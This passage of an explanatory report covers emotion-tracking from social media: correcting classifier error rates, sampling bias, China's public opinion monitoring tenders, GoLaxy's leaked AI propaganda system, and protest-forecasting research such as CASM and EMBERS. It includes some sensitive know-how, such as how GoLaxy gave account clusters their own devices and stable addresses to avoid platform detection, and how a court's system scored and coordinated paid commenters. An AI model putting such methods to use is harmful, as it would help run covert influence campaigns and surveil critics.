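*Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) provides the closest evidence on whether errors cancel out in video, though it covers topics rather than moods. An AI model assigned TikTok videos to hashtags correctly about 82% of the time, but it estimated the share of funny videos at 10.7% when the true share was 5.0%. Hand-labelling 100 of 1,000 videos and adjusting for the model's mistakes reduced the errors. On a second dataset, the most accurate set-up got the direction of one effect wrong.

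### Why rare emotions are hard to count

Fear, sadness and tension were all uncommon in the eMotions dataset, and rare emotions are where false alarms do the most damage. Suppose an office scans 10,000 videos, of which 2% are tense. Its classifier catches 40% of the tense videos, about the same as AV-CANet, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example.)

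The classifier flags 570 videos, but only 80 of them, or 14%, are tense. If the true share of tense videos doubles to 4%, the number of flags rises only 12%, to 640, and an analyst watching the raw count might ignore the increase.

An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of tense videos that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of other videos that it wrongly flags. The formula gives the correct result in both cases. In the first, the result is (0.057 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, and in the second it is 4%.

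Now suppose that the false-positive rate creeps up to 6% and nobody notices. The true share is still 2%, but the analyst keeps subtracting 5%:

| Situation | True share | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 5% | 80 | 490 | 2.0% |
| Tension doubles | 4% | 5% | 160 | 480 | 4.0% |
| Classifier drifts | 2% | 6% | 80 | 588 | 4.8% |

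A change of one percentage point in the error rate produces a larger apparent rise than a real doubling of tension. Scanning more videos would not correct this. It would make the office very confident in the wrong answer, because the margin of error from sampling would shrink from about 1.4 percentage points either way with 10,000 videos to about 0.14 with a million.

A classifier's false-positive rate could easily drift upward in this way while the public mood stays the same. If cooking channels adopt a suspenseful drum track, a classifier that relies on sound may start flagging recipe videos. One that relies on captions could wrongly flag a meme in which students joke about being doomed before exams. If an app becomes popular in a new region, a classifier could also mislabel videos in the local dialect, since its training data may not have included how people there joke or complain.

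The remedy is to keep checking fresh samples by hand. Measuring a 5% false-positive rate to within one percentage point requires checking about 1,800 videos that are not tense, and the office would have to repeat this whenever trends change. The checkers would also disagree with one another, as the eMotions annotators did.

### Who is missing from the data

Even if every post is labelled correctly, the results describe only the people who post. In the preprint of the Austrian study, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021) report that about 18% of respondents to a representative survey had a Twitter account and 7% had one at Der Standard. Both groups were younger, better educated and more male than the population.

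Only 1% to 2% of tweets carry a location, which narrows the sample further. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used 2.6 billion such tweets from the United States. It found that residents of rural counties report more mental distress in health surveys than city dwellers do, yet their tweets express less depression. Iacus and colleagues suggest that stigma and poor internet access keep rural distress offline, although they did not test this directly.

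Ranking towns by posts about distress can put them in the wrong order if distressed people in some towns are more likely to post. In an invented example, 10% of people in one town are distressed and 10% of those post about it, while in another town 5% are distressed and 30% of those post. People who post about their distress make up 1% of the first town and 1.5% of the second, so an agency that relied on posts would send its counsellors to the second town, even though distress is twice as common in the first.

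People who fear that officials are reading their posts may say less or word things differently, which researchers call a chilling effect. A crackdown could therefore improve a government's mood index while making the public angrier. Deleting critical posts would also improve the index, unless analysts count the deleted posts.

Bots add posts that reflect nobody's mood. Garcia and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 100 followers or more than 100,000, and their data left out accounts that Twitter had suspended. The American index includes automated accounts because methods for detecting them vary over time and between languages. Strict filters can weaken the correlation with surveys. In Austria, raising the upper limit on followers from 5,000 to 100,000 increased the correlation from 0.63 to 0.71.

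### Uses that benefit the public

*Dashboard of Sentiment in Austrian Social Media During COVID-19* describes a public website that Austrian researchers ran during the pandemic. Every morning at seven, their software collected posts from the newspaper Der Standard, Twitter and a chat platform for students, then updated the site's charts. The newspaper and the student platform had given permission. This is one of the few monitors whose builders later tested it against a survey, though the test covered only 20 days and left out the student platform.

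Other projects track distress during epidemics. *Temporal Dynamics of Influenza-Associated Anxiety Symptom Linguistic Markers on Weibo (2023-2024)* tracks expressions of anxiety on the Chinese platform through a flu season and relates them to the spread of the virus. A health service could use these readings to decide when to staff a helpline.

Disaster agencies could use mood readings to see where people are frightened, but rumours can distort them. *Divergent Emotional Patterns in Disinformation on Social Media?* (2025) examined tweets about the floods in Valencia, Spain, and found more sadness and fear in those containing disinformation than in others. Some of the disinformation exaggerated the death toll or warned of failing dams. A false warning can cause real fear, and an agency may want to respond with accurate information, but it should not send rescue boats based on mood readings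 alone.

None of these uses requires a file on any individual. Software has to read individual posts, but the agency needs only totals by region and week and can discard the names. The American index, for example, publishes figures only for counties and states. Totals are not enough to find a family on a roof, which requires the particular message and its location, or to offer help to a particular user who seems suicidal. Some research also profiles individuals where a total might do. *When Infodemic Meets Epidemic*, a review of studies on social media and epidemics, covers work that estimated the rate of depression from Reddit posts and work that predicted the psychological profiles of Weibo users.

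Making an index more representative can require personal data. Garcia and colleagues needed each user's gender, and Jaidka and colleagues estimated age, gender, income and education from what people wrote. An agency can avoid such profiling by checking its totals against an anonymous survey instead. The Austrian team did this with survey answers that Der Standard did not link to user accounts.

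## China's public opinion monitoring industry

Chinese government offices have bought public opinion monitoring since at least 2007. Most of them want to learn of a complaint before it spreads and before their superiors hear about it, which a survey can't help them do.

### Why officials buy monitoring

Ohlberg traces demand for monitoring to the Communist Party's view of public anger as a threat to its rule. When an online controversy gets out of control, the Party treats it as a failure of governance, and the careers of the officials involved can suffer. According to ChinaFile, the system also rewards officials who keep negative information from reaching Beijing, although they can lose their jobs if they botch a cover-up.

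In July 2016, the General Office of the State Council (2016), which serves China's cabinet, directed governments at every level and all their departments to set up ways of monitoring, assessing and responding to public opinion about their work. If a controversy involves a major emergency, the department responsible must hold a press conference within 24 hours. It must respond to other controversies within 48 hours. Its responses count towards its performance assessment, and superiors can reprimand officials who neglect the work. Further rules that November gave officials five hours to release authoritative information about a major emergency (Zhejiang Online, 2017).

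Responding to public opinion may have only a small effect on an official's routine score. Xinyang Municipal Government's 2016 plan for open-government work, *信阳市2016年政务公开工作要点实施方案*, gave that work a weight of at least 4% in performance assessments, and responding to public opinion is only one part of it. A single incident that embarrasses a superior probably matters more.

The deadlines make some kind of monitoring hard to avoid, since an office that discovers a complaint after three days has already missed the 48-hour limit. Ohlberg credits the directive with boosting the industry, although it did not instruct offices to hire companies.

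### Who buys and who sells

Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers in the contract awards that ChinaFile examined, followed by the police. Other buyers included prosecutors, land bureaus and the Export-Import Bank of China. Most were interested mainly in their own affairs. For example, a border inspection station in Shenzhen wanted to search Hong Kong and Taiwanese media for negative opinion about itself.

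About 40 Party and state offices in Beijing each sought their own monitoring system. Offices rarely share data, partly because their staff compete with one another for promotion. Liucheng, a county in southern China, tried to buy one system for all its departments, including a function that ranked the departments by how favourably the public viewed them.

This demand supports many vendors, and Ohlberg found no dominant national provider. Beijing TRS, a publicly listed company, names the Ministry of State Security among its customers. Eefung, based in Changsha, runs a joint research centre with a military university. Many other vendors belong to state media groups such as People's Daily and Xinhua, which can offer buyers a connection to the central government as well as software. Xinhua's data subsidiary, for example, gives local officials an internal channel for reporting major incidents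 directly to central authorities.

Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had punished for warning about COVID-19, died in February 2020. Within hours, according to ChinaFile, the "Word Emotion Internet Intelligence Research Institute" of one vendor, Warming High-Tech, was drafting a report for central authorities. The report described the public's "grief and indignation" and advised officials to give more help to affected regions, respond promptly to people's demands, praise Li's contribution, and shut down rumours and malicious information from "foreign forces".

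### From collection to alert to report

Tenders describe the daily work in more detail. For example, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Sports' *彩票市场舆情管理项目需求* sets out requirements for a year of managing public opinion about the city's sports lottery.

The contractor collects material by keyword from news sites, forums, microblogs, apps and short-video platforms, including Douyin and Kuaishou. It must also cover at least 40 television channels, 3,000 newspapers and magazines, and 10,000 popular accounts on the messaging app WeChat. It uses a separate keyword list to track the people and business matters most important to the lottery.

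A team of at least eight people, each with three years' experience, then decides what to pass on. Alerts go out by text message, email or WeChat. Staff send them from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and the software sends them overnight. Anything major must reach the lottery's contact person within ten minutes. Each alert about a negative story includes advice, such as to keep monitoring it or to publish a statement.

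The contractor also writes weekly, monthly and annual reports, with charts of how far stories spread, where they came from and how sentiment was distributed. In a sudden crisis, the lottery gets a special report on commenters' views and attitudes, the main risks and how other organisations handled similar cases. The contractor must also prepare a response plan and run a training session or drill.

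Eefung divides similar work among separate products. Its Eagle Eye Speed Reading System monitors news sites and portals, its Eagle Strike Early Detection System monitors social networks and issues warnings, and its Eagle Eye Early Report System helps analysts write up the results. Eefung also makes the system that the Lanzhou traffic police wanted for burying criticism. Jeffrey Knockel, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told ChinaFile that such systems always make mistakes, but that burying a post makes it hard for its author to tell whether it was censored.

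Other buyers set their own time limits. Police in Zherong, a county in southeastern China, wanted new posts collected within three minutes, and preferably within one. Liucheng wanted "emergency warning and handling" within 15 minutes of a match with its blacklist or whitelist. These limits do not define how much anger should trigger a warning.

The lottery tender also requires that the service miss no alerts and raise no false ones. No monitoring service could honestly promise this, since catching more complaints also means raising more false alarms. The contractor can probably sign anyway, because the acceptance clause requires only a final project report, including the weekly and monthly reports, in PDF and Word.

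### What the tenders specify about video

The lottery tender mentions Douyin and Kuaishou but doesn't require software that recognises emotion in faces, voices or music. It requires full transcripts of television and radio news but not of short videos. The 500 minutes of video checking it specifies are for a proofreading tool that checks the lottery's own publications for spelling mistakes and sensitive political or religious content.

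A keyword search of captions would miss the factory clip if the worker said the town's name but the caption didn't include it. The report's "sentiment distribution" could be based entirely on text.

In August 2026, Shanghai Open University's *网络信息采集分析服务* (2026) invited bids for a project worth up to 1.989 million yuan. The project covers short videos, livestream recordings, titles, hashtags and comments from Douyin, Kuaishou, the video site Bilibili and other platforms. The university describes the work as support for research and restricts it to public information. It doesn't say what the research is about and will supply the keywords after it hires the contractor.

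This project depends heavily on people. The contractor must station at least ten staff at the university, label the material by hand and provide 24-hour cover during sudden incidents. To pass the final inspection, it must deliver at least 3,500 usable records and 120 reports, along with staff attendance records. If work began on the day bidding closed, the minimum would average only about 35 records a day. The tender sets no accuracy standard for the labels and lists no emotion categories.

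Some research on "short-video" opinion is based on text. *短视频平台突发公共事件的网络舆情特征与应急舆情治理* (2025), a Chinese study meant to help governments respond to emergencies, examined reactions to the 2021 floods in Henan province. It used a sentiment word list to classify comments on Bilibili and found that most were positive. It did not analyze the videos' images or sound.

Contractors may use more advanced tools than their clients ask for. Multimodal models can already describe and transcribe a clip, and a vendor could add such a model without a change to the tender. But the tenders are evidence only that agencies are buying keyword searches, text analysis and manual labelling, not systems like AV-CANet.

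### Managing the commenters

Some offices also post their own comments. The people who write them are usually nicknamed the "50-Cent Party", after the fee they supposedly earn per post, but many are government employees or volunteers. Ohlberg puts the Communist Youth League's volunteer network at 20 million people.

Companies sell software to organise this work. "Army Dog", from the Beijing firm Zhongke Dianji, lets administrators assign tasks, distribute talking points, and coordinate when and where comments appear. The main features of a rival product from Beijing Wisdom Star are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Both products are designed for people to do much of the work.

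The Beijing High People's Court sought an unusually large system in 2019. ChinaFile reports that it wanted 10,000 accounts on the microblog Weibo and 20,000 on other sites, which would appear to belong to users in 40 cities. The system had to support at least 700 people working at once and publish 5,000 posts an hour. With 700 people working, each would need to post about once every eight minutes, a manageable pace for a person.

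The court also wanted software to score the commenters. Recycled comments and those of three characters or fewer would earn no points, and late comments would earn fewer than prompt ones. A comment containing words alluding to paid or organised commenting would lose six points, and the system would not publish it.

Liucheng wanted more automation. It asked for a library of ready-made comments, tagged by topic, and software to screen out any that were too similar. Generative AI makes it easier to write varied comments. Ohlberg expects it to help most abroad, where Chinese agencies lack staff with the language skills. She found that most systems in use still depended on human operators.

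Since offices rarely share data, another agency might have no list of the court's accounts and count their posts as genuine support.

### GoLaxy's move from monitoring to propaganda

GoLaxy, the Beijing company whose internal files leaked, grew out of this domestic market. Ohlberg traces the company to a software laboratory that the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology established in 1998. In 2009 GoLaxy was advertising a Public Opinion Monitoring System to government and corporate clients. Its promotional material cited the previous year's Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis the product could help manage.

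Defense One (2025) dates GoLaxy's founding to 2010, so the product seems to be older than the company in its present form. GoLaxy remains close to the academy, and its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. Defense One notes, however, that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which the academy develops technology and spins off companies that sell it to state institutions.

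Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received the leaked files in April 2025 through a link from a colleague, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He and his colleague Brett Benson revealed them in the New York Times that August, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages in September. GoLaxy denied everything when the newspaper asked for comment. Around the same time, Goldstein saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its relationships with government.

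In public, GoLaxy presented itself as a company that analysed public sentiment. The files describe a Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro (no relation to the camera brand), with four parts:

1. It collects political news and posts, follows which topics are growing, and monitors the sentiment and stance of major media and social media accounts.
2. It identifies the people and organisations behind an event and builds profiles of them.
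3. It uses AI to write and rewrite material for particular audiences.
4. It distributes the material through hundreds of fake accounts on platforms such as Twitter, Facebook and Telegram.

In its pitch, GoLaxy says that more than 50 people worked on the system, which draws on 8 million sources. As an example, the company describes monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong around the time of the territory's national security law and a planned American visit to Taiwan. It identified more than 3,000 main participants and more than 100 opinion leaders among them. The software then helped staff look for divisions among opponents and flaws in their arguments.

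A project on Taiwan aimed to label people by stance. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which reports on an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab, says that GoLaxy planned to collect at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or objective. Each group had to contain at least 1,000 key people. Setting this minimum before anyone had read the articles would encourage staff to put doubtful cases in whichever group was short of names.

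The files contain at least one finished monitoring product, a weekly report on Taiwanese public opinion based on 634,448 items from late 2023, shortly before the island's presidential election. According to the pitch, parts of GoPro were in use at the Ministry of State Security, in military intelligence and at the government office for Hong Kong affairs. A separate project overview lists the CAC as a client. GoLaxy apparently wrote the pitch for senior leaders of the academy, so it had reason to make its technology sound successful.

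The company had more trouble with its fake accounts. To make them behave like real people, it had to give each cluster of accounts its own device and a stable internet address, which made the accounts harder for platforms to detect but more expensive to run in large numbers. According to the files, the company also had limited funding and difficulty creating personas on Facebook. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four accounts to the company. Part of the evidence was that GoLaxy engineers had followed or befriended two of them. Researchers concluded that the accounts in the files were at an early stage of development and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns.

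The Record, by contrast, described GoLaxy's methods as "already operational". Evidence from the accounts supports the more cautious view, although better-disguised accounts might have gone unnoticed. GoLaxy's ability to collect and summarise posts is much better documented than its ability to change anyone's opinion.

### Monitoring in minority languages

Commercial AI models in China perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of speakers, which gives companies little reason to invest. The state has funded work on these languages instead, including at the Minzu University laboratory in Beijing that plans a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control".

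The laboratory's researchers want to detect sensitive content by marking and combining the words, audio segments, image areas and video moments that express sentiment. This is closer to multimodal emotion recognition than anything in the lottery or Shanghai tenders. The laboratory says it has built language resources for more than ten minority languages. It has formed a consortium with six regional universities to share data.

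Ryan and colleagues say the government is "in some cases already testing" such systems, but don't identify an agency that uses the laboratory's platform. They also found a 2025 job advertisement for a content reviewer who could read Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests companies still need people for this work. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch sought help moving a Tibetan language model to new servers, but this doesn't show that anyone used the model to monitor opinion.

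### Do the systems work?

The vendor Eefung says its reporting tool makes analysts more than ten times as efficient. Another vendor, GoLaxy, says that adding products from the AI company DeepSeek has improved its monitoring, but neither claim comes with a published test.

Technical requirements in tenders don't always reflect what a particular buyer needs. In 2018 Tibet's highest court asked for a system that covered 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums and achieved more than 95% accuracy in "page analysis". Six months later, an office in Beijing requested the same specifications. One office may have copied the other, or both may have used a vendor's standard text. The accuracy figure probably refers to extracting text from web pages, not to identifying the mood of that text.

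Another leak shows that Geedge Networks, which makes internet censorship equipment, wanted to use language models to combine data on people's browsing, movements and social ties and predict who might cause trouble. Its researchers complained in 2024 of a shortage of the chips that run such models and turned to simpler databases. Benson and Goldstein warn that predictive systems may be less accurate than their designers hope but can still do harm by flagging innocent people.

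The requests OpenAI has found in banned accounts, such as those about the "probe" and tracking "key persons", are stronger evidence of demand for monitoring tools than of working products. OpenAI has also described a user, apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked for help with a status report that mentioned 300 operators in one province. The operation ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers for tasks that included monitoring and profiling targets, so losing access to ChatGPT would not have stopped that work.

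Offices have nevertheless kept buying these services for well over a decade. A keyword alert can be useful even if the service's sentiment chart is wrong, because an official can read the linked post. A contract also gives an office something to show inspectors who ask how it is carrying out the 2016 directive.

### Service to citizens or control of criticism

Officials describe monitoring as a way of serving the public. *Chinese government calls for effective response to public* (2016), the State Council's English summary of the directive, presents it as a call for more open government. The full text partly supports this. It tells officials to stick to the facts and address what people are asking about, and it threatens those who seriously violate the public's right to know. It also tells officials to pass evidence of rumours that seriously endanger social order or national interests to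 the police and internet regulators.

Officials respond to many controversies. Zhejiang Online reported that the government had responded in 87% of more than 600 cases between January and November 2016, and within 48 hours in 73% of cases. The figures came from a research arm of the website of People's Daily, a newspaper with an affiliate that sells monitoring. The figures count any response, so they would include denials as well as solutions.

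The tenders mix public service with protection of the buyer. In 2017 the propaganda department of Fuzhou wanted to hear about floods, pollution and dangerous workplaces, but also about demonstrations and "speech attacking the Party committee system or government departments". A 2018 notice from the Gansu provincial government said monitoring should help "maintain leaders' good images". The lottery's contractor has to watch for irrational gambling and harm to ticket sellers' interests, which could help both gamblers and sellers. But the tender's stated purpose is to limit the reach of negative opinion as far as possible, to protect the lottery's reputation and guard against risk.

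Neither the lottery nor the Shanghai tender requires the contractor to record whether anyone solved the problem behind a complaint. Suppose two ticket sellers post videos saying that the lottery owes them money. One stops posting because the lottery pays, and the other because hardly anyone saw the video. The two cases could look the same in a report that measures only how far each complaint spread.

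## Predicting protests from social media posts

Many offices that buy monitoring in China want early warning of protests. Researchers have tested how much warning social media can give, mostly using text and sometimes photographs. The results depend on what counts as a warning.

Suppose one person commenting under the factory clip reports that 200 people are standing at the gate, another asks everyone to meet there on Saturday morning, and a third calls the owners shameless. Software can detect a protest already under way from the report of the crowd, and forecast one from the call to meet on Saturday. The insult shows only that somebody is angry, and most angry comments lead to no protest.

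### A day's notice on Weibo

Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, analysed 13.2 billion posts from the microblog Weibo, which they estimate were about 95% of all posts published there between 2009 and 2013. They compared the posts with 545 large protests, strikes and clashes that the broadcaster Radio Free Asia covered.

On the day before a strike, users in the same prefecture (the administrative level below a province) wrote an average of 48.1 posts containing strike-related words, compared with 2.5 on an ordinary day. For protests the figures were 54.3 and 4.4. As a check, Qin and colleagues made the same comparison for coal mine accidents, which nobody can announce in advance, and found no increase the day before.

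They then tested a simple alarm that went off whenever anyone in a prefecture used a strike-related word. Over three years it gave a day's notice of 115 of 130 strikes. But it went off on 104,241 of 346,020 prefecture-days, and only about one alarm in 900 preceded a strike on their list. An alarm that went off equally often at random would have caught about 39 of the strikes.

Qin and colleagues suggest paying people to read the posts behind each alarm. They estimate that this would have taken 2,080 hours for the whole country over the three years, which is very cheap. They based this estimate on reading the posts from the 100 prefecture-days with the most strike-related posts, which took two hours and turned up 23 strikes from their list and 14 others. Many of those days were probably the days of the strikes themselves, so the exercise shows that readers can detect a strike, but not that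 they could have picked the right prefecture the day before. In a random sample of 1,000 posts with strike-related words, 178 described a strike in progress and only five described a forthcoming one.

Even so, the posts contained information that was hard to get elsewhere. Coverage in 62 Chinese newspapers did not help predict when and where protests and strikes would happen. The predictions from posts did not take emotion into account. "Tears" and "driven nuts" were among the words most typical of strike posts, but Qin and colleagues did not test whether such words would have improved the predictions.

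### Telling protests from grievances

Zhang and Pan (2019), in *CASM*, describe a system that finds protests in both text and photographs. (The name stands for "collective action from social media".) It works in four steps:

1. Collect posts that contain at least one of 50 words common in descriptions of Chinese protests. This produced 9.5 million Weibo posts from 2010 to mid-2017.
2. Use one neural network to estimate from the text, and another to estimate from any photographs, the probability that a post describes a real protest.
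3. Score the likeliest posts again with a text network trained on harder examples.
4. Group the remaining posts by place and day, and count each group as one event.

For a post with a photograph, CASM combines the two probabilities:

p = β · (p_text + α · p_image) / (1 + α)

Here α is the weight of the photograph relative to the text, and β is a bonus for having a photograph at all, since people who post about protests often include one. In the final round α was 0.22, β was 1.14, and a post counted as a protest if p was above 0.66. A post whose text scored 0.60 would fail on its own, but adding a photograph that scored 0.90 would raise p to 0.75, and the post would pass.

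In a hand-checked sample, 66% of the posts that CASM flagged after the first round of scoring were about protests, and it found 73% of the protest posts. The text network had learned to recognise grievances more than protests, and many of CASM's mistakes were posts about demolished homes, unpaid wages or police violence that mentioned no protest. Zhang and Pan's assistants read 40,505 posts that the network had rated above 0.8, and only 24% described a protest. The hand-checked sample gave equal weight to all 50 words, which may explain why its figure was higher.

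Retraining on these mistakes raised the two figures to 79% and 90%. The 90% figure applies only to posts that contain one of the 50 words, so nobody knows what share of all protest posts CASM finds.

CASM identified 136,330 events. For the first half of 2016 it found 10,499, while GDELT, a database built from world news, had 299. CASM found few events in Tibet and Xinjiang, where internet controls are stricter and fewer people use Chinese-language platforms.

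CASM detects protests but does not forecast them. It does not use emotion labels, and Zhang and Pan removed emojis from the text before analysing it. Their false alarms suggest that anger would be poor evidence of a gathering, because the owner of a demolished house may be as angry as someone who is marching.

### Forecasting unrest in Latin America

The best-documented attempt at real forecasting is EMBERS, which began issuing alerts for ten Latin American countries in November 2012. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for it. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014) report in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* that the system emailed about 40 alerts a day to IARPA and MITRE, an outside organisation that checked them against newspaper reports.

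EMBERS drew on tweets, Facebook event pages, news, blogs, exchange rates and the use of Tor, a network that hides people's identities online. Five models made separate forecasts. One searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another counted protest-related words and combined the counts with economic and political data. The others searched for new protest vocabulary, tracked how messages spread between users, and extrapolated from recent protests.

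Each alert named a date, a city, a reason and a group of people. MITRE's comparison gave up to one point for each:

quality = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

date score = 1 − min(days of error, 7) / 7

Suppose an alert gets the date wrong by two days, names the right state but the wrong city, gives the right reason for the protest but wrongly predicts violence, and identifies the right group. It scores 0.71 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1 = 3.05, close to the average of 3.11 that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report.

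Lead time ran from the alert to the first newspaper report of the protest, not to the protest itself. If EMBERS sent an alert on Monday for a Tuesday protest that newspapers first reported on Thursday, the lead time was three days. Even an alert sent on Wednesday, the day after the protest, could have counted.

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) gives results for three years. In the table, precision is the share of alerts that matched an event, and recall is the share of events that matched an alert.

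| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

These figures are impressive, but loose matching rules inflated them. Under the basic rules, an alert could match any event in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, so in a country with daily protests, most alerts would match one. A simple model that projected the previous three months forward scored only about 0.4 points lower on quality than EMBERS, although the gap grew to 1.0 when alerts had to be within 300 km of the event. EMBERS had its clearest advantage in months of unusual unrest, such as June 2013 in Brazil, but it missed the start of the Brazilian protests.

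Social media helped the forecasting system EMBERS predict more protests but did not give the earliest warnings. When Muthiah and colleagues used only social media, lead time fell by 55% and recall (the share of protests predicted) fell by 14%. When they used only other sources, lead time rose by 30% but recall fell by 33%. Organisers often announced big protests in the news well in advance.

Emotion had a very small role in EMBERS. One of its five models used the average tone of news reports among many other inputs, and neither paper tests what tone added. During the June 2013 protests, about 68% of alerts came from the model that looked for announced dates. Two of the worst failures also involved dates. EMBERS lost track of protests in Brazil in March 2015 after a software change made it worse at reading dates in Portuguese, and it underestimated a wave of protests in Mexico that Twitter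 users had advertised as "#1Dmx", meaning 1 December.

Measuring anger may be of limited help in predicting spontaneous protests, which nobody announces. Muthiah and colleagues trace these protests to long-standing frustration suddenly released by a trigger, such as a video of police brutality. They say the difficulty is telling which events will act as triggers. A mood index might show that a city has been tense for months without showing which video will set off a protest.

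### Forecasting with language models

Some recent work still relies on announcements. In *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction*, Shukla and Sanghvi (2025) search news articles for the dates, places and organisations connected with planned protests. Their system is meant to help Indian officials prepare.

Other researchers use language models to forecast armed conflict. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) trains models on news text to predict whether conflict between two parties will escalate, ease or stay level. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compares a model's forecasts from memory with those it makes when also given statistics and a summary of the previous three months' news. Forecasts from memory may be unreliable for places the press seldom covers, and *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines this problem across conflict zones.

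*From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) presents a system for forecasting roadblocks, a common form of protest in Bolivia. The system follows a wider trend of using a statistical model for the regular pattern over time and a language model to help explain departures from it.

*Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* trains models to find Reddit comments in which people express participation in collective action, with an F1 score of 0.71. Such comments are probably more useful for forecasting than comments that express general anger, although the study does not use them to predict events.

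These projects work mainly with text and event records, and nobody appears to have published a system that forecasts protests from the emotion in short videos. Current multimodal models could help more simply, by reading a date on a placard or transcribing a call to meet. They would also be much less likely than EMBERS to have trouble with "#1Dmx". But they can't detect a plan that the organisers discuss only in person.

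### Why a ruler might leave complaints online

If posts give warning of trouble, the government loses that warning by deleting them. Qin and colleagues use this to explain why so much criticism stayed on Weibo. They argue that Beijing depends on local governments, which make many decisions but also control the local press and internal reports, so local officials can hide their own failures. Beijing has other sources, including the confidential reports of state media, but these cover fewer places than millions of users do.

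The argument also assumes that people complain in public because they expect the central government to act. Qin and colleagues estimate that their data contain roughly 668,000 posts about specific corruption cases written before any official action. They found no sign of large-scale punishment, since people who wrote about protests or corruption kept posting about as much as other users. This comparison doesn't cover people who were too frightened to post at all.

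To test whether the complaints were informative, Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials whom the authorities later charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not charged. Two to seven months before the charge, the charged officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts about corruption, and the others in 0.4. But investigating everyone with at least one such post would have been a poor strategy, because it would have picked out only 67 of the 200 charged officials (34%), along with 125 of the other 480 (26%). Posts can also predict a charge because the central authorities have already turned against an official and allow criticism, although Qin and colleagues found no evidence of this in the one prominent case they examined.

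Deleting a post does not necessarily destroy the information in it, because the platform can keep a copy for the authorities to read. The best argument that deletion still deprives the authorities of information is that people who see complaints disappear have less reason to write new ones. A local official who can get posts removed may also be able to keep a scandal from Beijing.

In *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024) estimate that Weibo made a protest in one city more likely to be followed by others elsewhere within two days. Relative to the average, the increase was 34% for protests and 21% for strikes. To separate Weibo's effect from older ties between cities, they measured how closely protests in different cities were linked before Weibo existed. They estimate that by 2013, the largest wave of protests in a single week would have affected cities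 with about 6% of China's population without Weibo, and nearly 15% with it. This evidence points against Qin and colleagues' 2017 view that social media might make large, regime-threatening protests less likely if a government deleted calls to gather but left grievances online.

Posts that helped to organise protests were scarce throughout. Most posts described the cause of an event and people's reactions to it, and many of the most shared posts expressed anger at the government. So the posts from which the government learns about grievances can also spread protest. Emotion may be part of the reason, but Qin and colleagues could not separate it from another explanation, in which people who hear of a protest elsewhere infer that it may be safe to hold their own.

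The trade-off may have changed since 2013, when the posts in both studies end. The Chinese state now has many more ways to learn about grievances without letting people discuss them in public.

### Risk algorithms in Chinese local government

One such source is the grid worker, usually a paid community worker who watches over an assigned neighbourhood and uploads reports through an app. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a wave of proposals to feed these reports into AI models, along with camera footage, sensor readings and social media posts. The table separates these proposals from older police systems for which there is evidence of use.

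| Project | Data | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council's "AI+" policy, August 2025 | Not specified | Security work by people and AI, including early warning | Plan |
| Sichuan University, March 2025 | Video, social media, sensors | Warn grid workers of incidents | Patent |
| Guizhou Normal University, August 2025 | Reports on personality, emotional state, criminal record and mental illness | Predict "social governance incidents" | Patent |
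| Fujian Police Academy, December 2025 | Cameras, sound sensors, official reports | Flag a crowd as it forms | Patent |
| Hunan police platform, shown in a 2018 handbook | Hotel stays, journeys, phone calls, bank records | Warn of "high risk" people arriving | Practice |

The Fujian system would detect a gathering rather than forecast one. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes similar detection. The Guizhou proposal is much more ambitious, because it would use an OpenAI model to judge danger based on a person's "long-term emotional states" and "exposure to negative cultural influences". The proposal does not explain how anyone would measure those influences.

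Another patent, from a university of political science and law in Chongqing, targets petitioners, people who ask officials to put right a wrong. Noise sensors and facial recognition would alert police when a petitioner showed strong emotion in a meeting. The system would also class people as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, had lacked steady work for over a year, were homeless, or had not left home for seven days. Several of these criteria measure hardship, and a petitioner might well raise their voice because an official has ignored them for years.

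An inventor can file a patent without a working system or a customer, and China Media Project treats full deployment as an open question. There is better evidence for the Hunan platform. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) reproduces screenshots of it from a handbook published by Tsinghua University. The screenshots show police tracking people's movements and contacts, but not predicting protests from emotion.

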